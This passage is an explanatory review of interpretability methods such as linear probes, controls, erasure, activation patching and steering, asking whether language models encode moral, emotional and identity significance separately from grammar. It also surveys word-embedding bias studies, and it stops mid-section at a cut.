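# Do language models represent emotional, moral and identity significance separately from grammar?

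## What would it mean for a model to represent significance separately from grammar?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Good prediction draws on more than one kind of information. After "The keys to the cabinet", grammar makes the word "are" more likely than "is", because "keys" is plural. After a paragraph in which a woman finds out that her sister has lied to her for years, an angry reply is more likely than a remark about the weather, because of what such a lie means to people. Here, "significance" means whatever makes a sentence sad, or an account of a wrong, or a remark about a particular group, as opposed to how the sentence is built.

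Researchers can record the numbers that a model computes on its way to a prediction and use them to study whether the model represents grammar and significance separately. "Separately" has at least four meanings, some easy to satisfy and some very demanding, and telling them apart requires a few technical concepts.

### From words to hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of commonly thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, sixteen in a small model and several dozen in a large one. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

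Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, write out the step from one layer to the next. Apart from some rescaling, it is a sum:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms each token's vector on its own. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the hidden state after layer ten is the original vector plus everything the first ten layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

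In "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", the vector for "woman" starts out the same. In higher layers, attention can add information from the verb, making the two vectors differ. The vector for "She" also changes from layer to layer, but at each layer it is the same in both sentences, because attention in these models includes only a token's own position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Information about the whole sentence therefore builds up towards its end and in the upper layers.

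A hidden state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A property such as "describes a wrong" has a direction if moving along some fixed line in that space means having more or less of the property. Barez and colleagues report that single numbers often respond to several things that look unrelated to a human, so researchers mostly look for directions instead of a single number that tracks the property.

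The classic example comes from older, simpler word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current interest in directions partly to that finding. To measure how far a hidden state lies along a direction, one multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the products. A toy hidden state (3, 1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8) give (3 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.6. A real hidden state has a score like this on each of thousands of directions.

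The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode properties as directions. The strong form, which covers all properties, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line can capture. The weak form, that some properties have directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the property and the texts.

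It can be hard to define a property in the way a model represents it. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of a small model that had learned from records of Othello games. Classifiers that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the classifiers instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy at one layer rose to 99 per cent, though only the description of the property had changed. Similarly, a failure to find a direction for "moral" or "emotional" may mean that the researchers' definition doesn't match the model's representation.

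### What counts as significance, and what counts as grammar

A text can have emotional significance without containing an emotion word. "Every evening she sets a place for him at the table, and every evening it stays empty" names no feeling, but most readers will find it sad. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, uses similar prompts, including one from a user whose dog has died and who does not know what to do with its things. If a model encodes the sadness of such a text, that does not show that the model feels anything.

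The pair of sentences about the woman is an example of a difference in moral significance, because betraying someone normally wrongs them and greeting them does not. It is one of 240 pairs that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built for *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*. In each pair, one sentence describes a moral matter and the other does not.

Identity-based significance lies in the names and group terms that mark who is meant. "The landlord asked Fatima for references" and "The landlord asked Emily for references" have the same structure, but many readers will guess that the two women differ in religion or family background. A group term, as in "the Catholic family", makes the identity explicit. Marking who is meant differs from holding a stereotype about them. Lee and colleagues point out that two studies of models used the label "gender", but one looked at word pairs like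 "king" and "queen" and the other at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. A direction in a model that represents one need not represent the other.

Emotional, moral and identity significance are all part of meaning, but meaning is much wider. "She greeted the woman" and "She telephoned the woman" mean different things, and both have essentially no moral weight. So an experiment that finds that a model represents meaning separately from grammar doesn't show whether it represents moral weight separately.

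Grammar here means syntax, which covers word order, agreement ("she walks", "they walk") and sentence structure, or how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Experimenters vary it in two ways. Reblitz-Richardson breaks it, turning "She handed the finished report" into "She handed finished the report". In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) keep every sentence well formed and compare different structures. They count "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" as syntactic twins because the parts of speech come in the same order. The two methods test slightly different things, since a model might have a general signal that something is wrong with a sentence and still represent its structure poorly.

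Grammaticality is the easier of the two to cross with moral weight:

| | Morally loaded | Morally neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | She betrayed the woman. | She greeted the woman. |
| Ungrammatical | She betrayed woman the. | She greeted woman the. |

Sentences in the same column differ only in word order, and sentences in the same row differ only in the verb. The ungrammatical sentence on the left still describes a betrayal. In this table, you can't infer a sentence's moral weight from whether it is grammatical, or the reverse. Emotional weight can also vary while grammar stays fixed. Sofroniew and colleagues used the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", which changes from a routine remark to a description of an emergency when the number is large enough.

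That independence is a fact about text, and any test of a model depends on it. If every ungrammatical sentence in an experiment also described a wrong, nobody could tell a model with two signals from a model with one. But the examples in the table favor the hypothesis. Their moral difference depends on a single verb, so the associations of the word "betrayed" might account for whatever a classifier finds. The table also changes word order only in ways that make the sentence ungrammatical. A reordering that keeps the sentence grammatical, as in "The woman betrayed her", changes who did the wrong.

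### Four things "separately" can mean

The most modest claim is that significance and grammaticality can each be read from a model's hidden states without knowing the other. A simple classifier, called a probe, would separate loaded sentences from neutral ones whether or not the grammar was intact, and another would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones whatever the verb. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for moral weight, sentiment and syntax on a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, and all three did far better than chance. But the moral pairs kept their sentence structure fixed, so the result does not show that the moral probe would work on ungrammatical sentences.

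If both probes worked on all four cells of the table, the two properties would need at least two directions, though these could still lie very close together. With only one direction, the four sentences would be points on a line. One cut-off would have to separate the two morally loaded sentences from the other two, and another would have to separate the two grammatical sentences from the other two. No ordering of the four points allows both.

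Another kind of claim is that each property is clearest at different layers. Acevedo and colleagues found this for syntax and general meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model. Meaning stood out most in the central layers, while syntax stayed prominent over a wider range. This suggests that the model handles the two differently, but two properties could peak at different layers and still share a direction where their ranges overlap. The stronger claims below don't require a difference in depth, since properties that peak at the same layer could still share nothing.

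More demanding is the claim that each property has its own direction, so that removing one leaves the other. Here the geometry can be exact. Draw an arrow from the average hidden state of the neutral sentences to the average of the loaded ones, and another from the ungrammatical average to the grammatical one. To remove the moral arrow *m* from a hidden state *h*, subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

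*h* − (*h·m* / *m·m*) *m*

Afterwards the two moral averages coincide, and the length of the grammatical arrow is multiplied by the sine of the angle between it and the moral arrow. The grammatical arrow keeps its full length if that angle is 90 degrees, half its length if it is 30 degrees, and none if the arrows point the same way.

A right angle between two directions is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues note this objection to earlier work on right angles between concepts. A persuasive experiment has to show that removing the moral direction erases the moral difference but preserves the grammatical one, and that removing an irrelevant direction does not have the same effect. Separation can also be asymmetric, which a yes-or-no answer would hide.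 When Acevedo and colleagues removed meaning from pairs of sentences with the same syntax, the hidden states in each pair stayed about as similar as before. Removing syntax from pairs of paraphrases made their hidden states noticeably less similar. On that measure, syntax is more separate from meaning than meaning is from syntax.

The word "direction" can refer to two different mathematical objects. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an arrow between two averages is not the same kind of object as a probe's weights, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Stretching one axis of the space to twice its length doubles the arrow's component on that axis, but the probe's weight on it must halve to give the same scores. A probe may also put weight on a dimension only to cancel out irrelevant variation. A study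 that finds the best direction for reading moral significance has therefore not necessarily found the direction along which moral significance changes.

The strongest claim is that each property influences the output independently of the other. None of the evidence above establishes this, because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues stress this difference between forming a representation and using it. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that emotion directions shifted which of two activities the model preferred, which is evidence that the model uses those representations. Because the answers were single letters, A or B, the experiment doesn't show whether the same intervention would have left the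 grammar of a longer reply intact. To support the full claim, shifting the hidden states along the moral direction would have to change, say, how much blame a continuation contains while its sentences stay well formed, and shifting them along the grammatical direction would have to make the sentences ungrammatical without changing the amount of blame.

Even if moral significance had its own direction in the residual stream, the model would not have a separate moral module. Directions can vary independently without being separate parts of the model, just as a ship's latitude and longitude can change independently without being parts of the ship. Every layer adds to the same vector, and Barez and colleagues note that nothing in the residual stream makes its individual numbers the natural units, so a direction typically runs across many of them. There may also be far more properties than dimensions,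 in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap.

A model may also encode a concept in more ways than the one direction researchers find. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may still encode refusal in other places and in other shapes. Similarly, an experimenter who removes a moral direction at one layer could leave moral information intact elsewhere, perhaps along a curve that no straight line would capture.

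## How do researchers test for a separate representation?

Some methods only read a model's hidden states, and others change them while the model runs. Controls matter as much as the measurement because both kinds of method can give a positive result for the wrong reason.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns a hidden state *h* into a single score:

score = *w·h* + *b*

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe classifies a sentence as "significant" if the score is above zero and "neutral" otherwise. To train a probe, researchers run the model on a few hundred labelled sentences, save the hidden states at one layer, and adjust *w* and *b*, but not the model itself, until the probe's classifications fit the labels. They then test the probe on new sentences.

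A sentence has one hidden state per token, but the probe takes a single vector. Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states across tokens, as do Choi and Weber (2026) in their study of emotion, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. Averaging obscures word order, which matters a great deal for grammar. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged the token vectors instead of joining them end to end, sentences with the same syntax looked less alike and paraphrases looked more alike. Averaging therefore biases the comparison towards meaning.

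High accuracy shows that the right weights can extract the label from that layer. It doesn't show that the model itself extracts the label, or that training put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a simple sentiment probe on BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing its trained weights with random numbers. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. On 300 sentences from film reviews, the probe still did better than guessing, because even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the model and counting only what the trained model adds.

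A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models encode the letters in words, notes that information a linear probe misses may be present at another token or in a nonlinear form.

### Controls for probes

A powerful enough probe can memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes memorize in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. No language model could have learned those labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them.

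A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, while a probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The extra layer therefore added almost no accuracy on real grammar but a lot of memorization. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with the extra layer. Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. The first layer may have scored higher only because word identity is easier to read there.

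*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorization in a way real language doesn't. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its label in a control task never varies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were run on a random model instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe.

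Random labels are still useful as a control if they preserve the shortcut researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate hidden states that led to success from those that didn't. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between the states and success. All 50 of their main probes outperformed this control. A study of moral significance could likewise shuffle labels within each sentence pattern.

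The more pressing worry is that a probe for significance may only detect particular words, such as "betrayed". To measure how well words alone predict the label, researchers train a classifier on word counts, which ignore order and context. Its accuracy is the lexical floor, and only probe accuracy above this floor can count as evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because word counts treat "humiliate" and "shame" as unrelated, while a model's vectors for the two words may be similar even without context, so a probe could exceed the floor using individual words alone.

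Held-out construction transfer is a harder test, in which researchers train the probe on some sentence patterns and test it on another with different contrast words. For example, they might train it on pairs where the motive decides the moral status of an act (lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother), then test it on pairs where the recipient decides it (giving the last loaf to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger). Memorizing "humiliate" wouldn't help the probe classify "wealthy". Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe scored 85 per cent on this kind of test, compared with 60 per cent for word counts. Success shows that the probe's direction generalizes across these patterns, but the direction might represent general pleasantness rather than moral weight, since pleasantness could also differ within the pairs in every pattern.

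Other controls apply to the dataset. Neutral texts have to match the significant ones in everything except significance, including length, topic and style. If the moral sentences are about people and the neutral ones are about electrical circuits, a probe can score well just by detecting which topic a sentence is about.

Researchers also have to keep both members of a pair together, in either the training data or the test data. If the probe trains on "She betrayed the woman", labelled moral, and is then tested on "She greeted the woman", the shared words bias it towards "moral", which is wrong. This kind of leak can push accuracy below chance. When near-duplicates share a label, the leak inflates accuracy instead.

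*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies whether models encode what causes what, and it uses a strict definition of "encodes". The probe must recover the right answer, reverse that answer on a minimal pair where the truth is reversed, and beat both a sham direction and a random one, which must stay at chance. Few claims about moral or emotional directions are backed by all of these tests.

### When accuracy reaches the ceiling

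Once a probe is right nearly every time, its accuracy has almost no room to rise. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the accuracy of a simple moral probe through the training of OLMo-2 1B. It averaged 94 per cent after 4,000 steps and 95 per cent after 36,000, so it couldn't show whether the representation changed in between. Accuracy also can't rank two datasets or two layers that both score 99 per cent. Small test sets make comparisons even less reliable. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's breakdowns by type of moral concern, the test had only 16 sentences, so two sentences made the difference between 100 and 87.5 per cent.

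Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the hidden states and measures how much it takes to push the probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. The probe tolerates more noise when the two classes lie farther apart. In one experiment, three copies of a partly trained model were trained further, one on fables and fairy tales, one on plain statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writing. The moral probe scored 74, 75 and 75 per cent, but it tolerated the least noise on the copy trained on plain statements.

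The noise test can mislead when activations differ in scale between layers. Activations in late layers were about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise disrupted the early layers far more. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for scale, most of the apparent difference between layers disappeared, and so did the apparent changes after accuracy had levelled off. The gap between the three copies shrank to about a third of its size and was only just distinguishable from zero. The method can therefore reveal differences that accuracy does not, but the evidence that it found large ones here is weak.

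### The difference of means

The arrow between two averages, or difference-of-means vector, needs no training:

*v* = average *h* over significant texts − average *h* over neutral texts

Any two groups of texts will differ a little on average, so a nonzero *v* is not evidence by itself. It becomes evidence if *h·v* sorts new texts correctly, but *v* still contains every average difference between the groups, whether or not that difference is related to significance.

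For example, a toy model could represent significance and grammaticality completely separately in a two-dimensional space, with significance on the first axis and grammaticality on the second. A significant, grammatical sentence would sit at (1, 1) and a neutral, ungrammatical one at (−1, −1).

With equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence, the significant ones average (1, 0) and the neutral ones average (−1, 0). The difference, (2, 0), lies exactly along the significance axis.

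Now suppose that three in four significant sentences are grammatical, but only one in four neutral ones is. The averages become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and their difference is (2, 1). The supposed significance vector now points partly towards grammaticality because the researchers chose different sentences, although the model hasn't changed.

A linear probe can do better on the same lopsided data. The first axis separates these points perfectly, so a probe that maximizes the gap between the classes puts all its weight on that axis. With noisy hidden states, the first axis would no longer be fully reliable, and the probe would also use grammar, because grammar helps predict the label in that sample. Balancing the data protects both methods.

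### Cosine similarity

To compare two directions *u* and *v*, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the lopsided example, the cosine between (2, 1) and the grammar axis (0, 1) is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the model entangles significance with grammar.

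A cosine near zero is just as easy to misread, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With *n* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*n*. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions, which is small for a current model. A cosine of 0.02 between a moral direction and a grammar direction is therefore what researchers would expect even if one of them were noise.

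The random baseline is also only a rough guide, because hidden states don't vary equally along all their dimensions. If most of the variation lies along a few dimensions, unrelated directions will overlap more than 1/√*n* suggests. Researchers can get a better baseline by shuffling the labels, recomputing the vectors and measuring their cosines. Yao, Li and Liu distinguish arrows from probe weights, so comparing a difference-of-means vector with a probe's weights mixes two kinds of object.

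### Erasure by projection

Erasure tests separation more directly. As before, it subtracts from a hidden state *x* the part that lies along a direction *v*, leaving *x* − (*x·v* / |*v*|²) *v*. In the toy space, the effects of the two vectors are very different:

| Sentence | Before | After erasing (2, 0) | After erasing (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, grammatical | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
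| Significant, ungrammatical | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.6, −1.2) |
| Neutral, grammatical | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| Neutral, ungrammatical | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |

Erasing (2, 0) removes significance and leaves grammaticality untouched, as intended. Erasing (2, 1) damages grammar by reducing the distance between the nearest grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 2 to 0.89. A grammar probe would still classify all four sentences correctly, so reporting only accuracy would hide the damage.

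Erasing (2, 1) also leaves some significance behind. It gives the significant and neutral sentences in the lopsided sample the same average, which meets the usual standard for erasure, but among the grammatical sentences, (−0.2, 0.4) and (−0.6, 1.2) are still easy to tell apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses this difference between erasing a property overall and erasing it within each class of another property. It also notes that the AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above the other, can differ from chance even when the averages are equal. In the toy sample, the AUROC is 9/16, or about 0.56, because grammaticality still gives some information about significance.

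The usual standard comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that no linear probe, trained in the normal way, can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average hidden state. One half of the proof relies on the fact that a linear probe's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every hidden state were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the probe would then get the same input for every class, so it could do no better than a constant guess. For a two-class property, projecting out a difference-of-means vector is enough to meet this standard.

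LEACE, the method the paper introduces, meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the hidden states. It rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction, applies the projection, and undoes the rescaling. In the lopsided sample, this reduces the average squared change from 1.4 to 1.25. However, LEACE can't correct the sample's imbalance, and significance can still be read from the hidden states of the grammatical sentences.

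A convincing erasure experiment needs balanced data and at least three measurements. These should show that the target property can no longer be read, that the other property still can, and that erasing an irrelevant direction leaves both readable. For this last check, Acevedo and colleagues erased the average vector of a randomly chosen, unrelated sentence pattern or meaning.

### Decodable and used

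Researchers call a property decodable if a probe can read it from the model's representations, whether or not the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from those representations. If BERT relies on the property to predict words, its predictions should get worse.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an erasure method that trains a probe, projects out the direction the probe found, and repeats on what is left until no probe beats guessing the most common class. Researchers applied it to BERT's last hidden state and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

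Probes correctly predicted whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time and whether it ended one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94 per cent. Erasing coarse parts of speech cut it to 62 per cent, while the matching random erasure cut it only to 90. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much erasure harmed word prediction. The finding applies to the step from the last layer to the output, and Elazar and colleagues note that phrase boundaries might still matter earlier in the network.

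INLP turned out to be a blunt instrument. To remove the grammatical relations between words, it took out 738 directions, and BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study and compared INLP with mean projection, which removes just one difference-of-means direction per class. Without any erasure, word prediction was again 94.1 per cent accurate. After erasure it was:

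| Property erased | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

For the first two properties, removing as many directions at random did more harm than INLP, so the drop to 8.7 per cent is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Mean projection did less damage, but the damage was specific to the erased property, and LEACE gave similar results. When the researchers gave the model the correct labels again, accuracy recovered to about 97 per cent after mean projection. After INLP it reached only 87 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed other information too. However, a few extreme hidden states can skew the averages that mean projection uses, which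 changes the direction it erases.

These experiments all concern grammar in an old model, but newer work on other properties shows the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials where a model had answered wrongly. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74 per cent of these trials, compared with about 2 per cent by chance, so the hidden state often contained the correct answer even though the model gave a different one.

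*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a query calls for, getting all three labels right in 94 per cent of cases. The model itself reached 68 per cent when asked directly and shown four examples. The comparison favors the probes, which learn the labelling scheme from a whole training set. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a successful emotion or morality probe predicts the model's answers.

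### Activation patching

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "She betrayed the woman. What she did was" and save the last token's hidden state at layer 10. The researcher then runs the model on the same text with "greeted" in place of "betrayed", and at layer 10 replaces the last token's hidden state with the saved one. If "wrong" becomes a more likely next word, the later layers are using something in the saved hidden state to predict it.

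What that something is depends on how well the two texts match. Copying a whole hidden state copies everything in it, including how common the verb is and what kind of story it suggests. To narrow this down, researchers can copy only the part along a direction *v*. With *h* as the original state and *h′* as the saved one:

*h* + ((*h′* − *h*)·*v* / |*v*|²) *v*

In the toy space, *h* = (−1, 1) represents a neutral sentence and *h′* = (1, 1) a significant one, and both are grammatical. Patching *h* along (2, 0) gives (1, 1), changing only the first coordinate. Patching along the contaminated vector (2, 1) gives (0.6, 1.8), so the second coordinate shifts too, even though both sentences had the same value for it. If the output then changed, researchers couldn't tell which shift caused it.

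*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reviews two further problems. Patching along a direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which makes an irrelevant direction look important, so a positive result shows only that a change at this point can alter the output. A model may also have backup pathways that keep the output the same when the pathway it normally uses is disabled, so a negative result doesn't show that the information is unused.

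Probing and patching can also give different results about which information matters. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applied both methods to models predicting two kinds of artificial sequence, to find out which statistics the models rely on. Probes easily decoded counts of adjacent pairs in both kinds, but in the patching tests, a smoothed count over longer stretches worked best across the two.

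### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states at some layer while the model writes:

*h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the opposite way. The direction can be a difference-of-means vector or, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes, one found with a probe. Choi and Weber used probe directions to shift the emotional tone of generated text.

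If adding a moral direction makes the model's continuations more condemning, the direction can influence moral content, but this doesn't show that the model uses it without steering. A large *α* may push the hidden state outside the range that ordinary text produces, and almost any push of that size will change the output, so the test needs at least a random vector of the same length as a control. A contaminated vector also steers grammar. In the toy space, adding (2, 1) to a neutral, ungrammatical sentence at (−1, −1) moves it to (1, 0), which is fully significant and halfway to grammatical.

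Steering also can't identify a unique direction for a property. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that some directions have almost no effect on later layers. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector changes its angle but not its effect, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

Researchers also compared two ways of making a vector for traits such as politeness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: taking the difference of means, and taking the axis along which the hidden states varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts steered with them never differed on the trait by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is another reason to be wary of cosines, since two directions at a wide angle may have similar effects on the text.

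The experiment is less conclusive than the argument because two vectors that both barely affect the output would also count as equivalent on this measure. In a related test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length one to the steering vector, which changes it only slightly if the steering vector is long.

Steering occasionally works where probes find nothing. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf (2026) of vectors that make a model carry out a task without being told to. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a nonlinear probe, failed to read the answer from the hidden states. So even if a probe fails to detect moral or emotional significance, the model may still use it.

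## How much could word associations alone explain?

A probe that separates sad texts from neutral ones may be responding only to the words in them. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) gives the example of a probe that separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence. The probe would succeed whether the model represents the anger or only the word "furious".

### Three versions of the explanation

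The simplest word-association explanation is that the hidden states encode which words are present, such as "devastated" or "betrayed", and the probe learns which of them predict the label.

A stronger version is that the model sums associations. Every word leans a little towards pleasant or unpleasant, and the score of a text is the total:

score = *a*(first word) + *a*(second word) + … + *a*(last word)

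Here *a* is a fixed number for each word, whatever the sentence. "Urn", "hospital" and "alone" could make a text score as sad although none of them names an emotion. A linear probe on the average of a model's token vectors, taken before the first layer, computes this kind of sum, apart from a constant, because scoring the average vector gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. This probe is a stricter baseline than the lexical floor because, unlike word counts, it can use similarities between words.

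The last version is topic detection. Obituaries tend to be sad and crime reports to describe wrongs, so a probe could score well by detecting the kind of text, even if the individual words were cheerful. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tried to rule this out by writing about grief in three settings: a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. If a model represented only the topic, its hidden states for grief after a death should resemble those for other emotions after a death rather than those for grief over a career. Keeman later doubled the number of topics to six because, with only a few, a representation of "financial betrayal" can be mistaken for a representation of anger.

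### What word vectors carry without any grammar

Research from the 2010s found that single words carry a lot of social and emotional information, so these explanations are hard to dismiss. Systems of that time, such as GloVe and word2vec, gave each word one vector that stayed the same in every sentence. GloVe built its vectors from counts of which words occur within ten words of each other, and those counts don't record sentence structure.

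Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to these vectors. In the Implicit Association Test, people pair words from different categories, and they respond faster when they associate the two. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones. In place of reaction times, Caliskan and colleagues used cosines between word vectors. For each flower or insect *w*, they computed

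*s*(*w*) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

and then the size of the effect:

*d* = (average *s* for flowers − average *s* for insects) / standard deviation of *s* over all of them

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" measured word associations in GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, and musical instruments more than weapons, at 1.53. Typical European American names were also more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were, at 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, at 1.81. These effects are large, since this measure can't exceed 2 when the groups are equal in size. Every association tested matched the human result.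 In a separate test, the association of 50 occupation words with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States.

However, *d* can be large even when both groups lean in the same direction, because it shows only that the groups differ. Suppose two young people's names have *s* values of 0.10 and 0.12 and two old people's names have 0.04 and 0.06. All four names lean pleasant, but *d* is 1.9. The real age test had the same pattern, with a *d* of 1.21. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that both groups of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, although the effect looks as if old people's names are unpleasant.

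Around the same time, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in word vectors instead of pairwise associations. They took word2vec vectors trained on Google News, computed the differences for ten pairs such as "she" − "he" and "daughter" − "son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They also placed occupations along the "she" − "he" line, where "nurse" and "librarian" fell near one end and "philosopher" and "warrior" near the other. Positions on this line correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

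Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated 150 analogies from "she" and "he". At least half of the ten raters judged 72 of them appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with the gender direction, ignoring sign, was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions. This overlap is small, so the evidence for a gender direction comes from how sensibly it orders the words.

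These vectors reflect more than which words appear side by side. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers mention what they find unusual, but the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female" because it depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears. However, the vectors don't capture what a sentence asserts. A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about the association tests, suggested that an article attacking the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link. The post includes no test of this, but one would expect it from a method that counts neighboring words.

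The same arithmetic gives any word a pleasantness score. Researchers have applied it to ordinary words such as "loyalty" and "hatred" in seven languages, and the scores broadly agree with people's ratings. But according to ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, word2vec and GloVe also place "Islam" and given names that are uncommon among white Americans on the negative side. A program that adds up such scores would rate a harmless sentence as more negative if it mentioned Islam or one of those names.

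### From words to moral scores

Moral judgments looked like a natural next step. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended a method that Jentzsch and colleagues had introduced in 2019. They first scored about 20,000 verbs by their closeness to positive and negative words, as in the association tests, and kept the 50 highest and the 50 lowest. They then put actions into ten questions, such as "Should I kill?", and used a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, to compare each question with its two answers:

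moral score = cosine(question, "Yes, I should") − cosine(question, "No, I should not")

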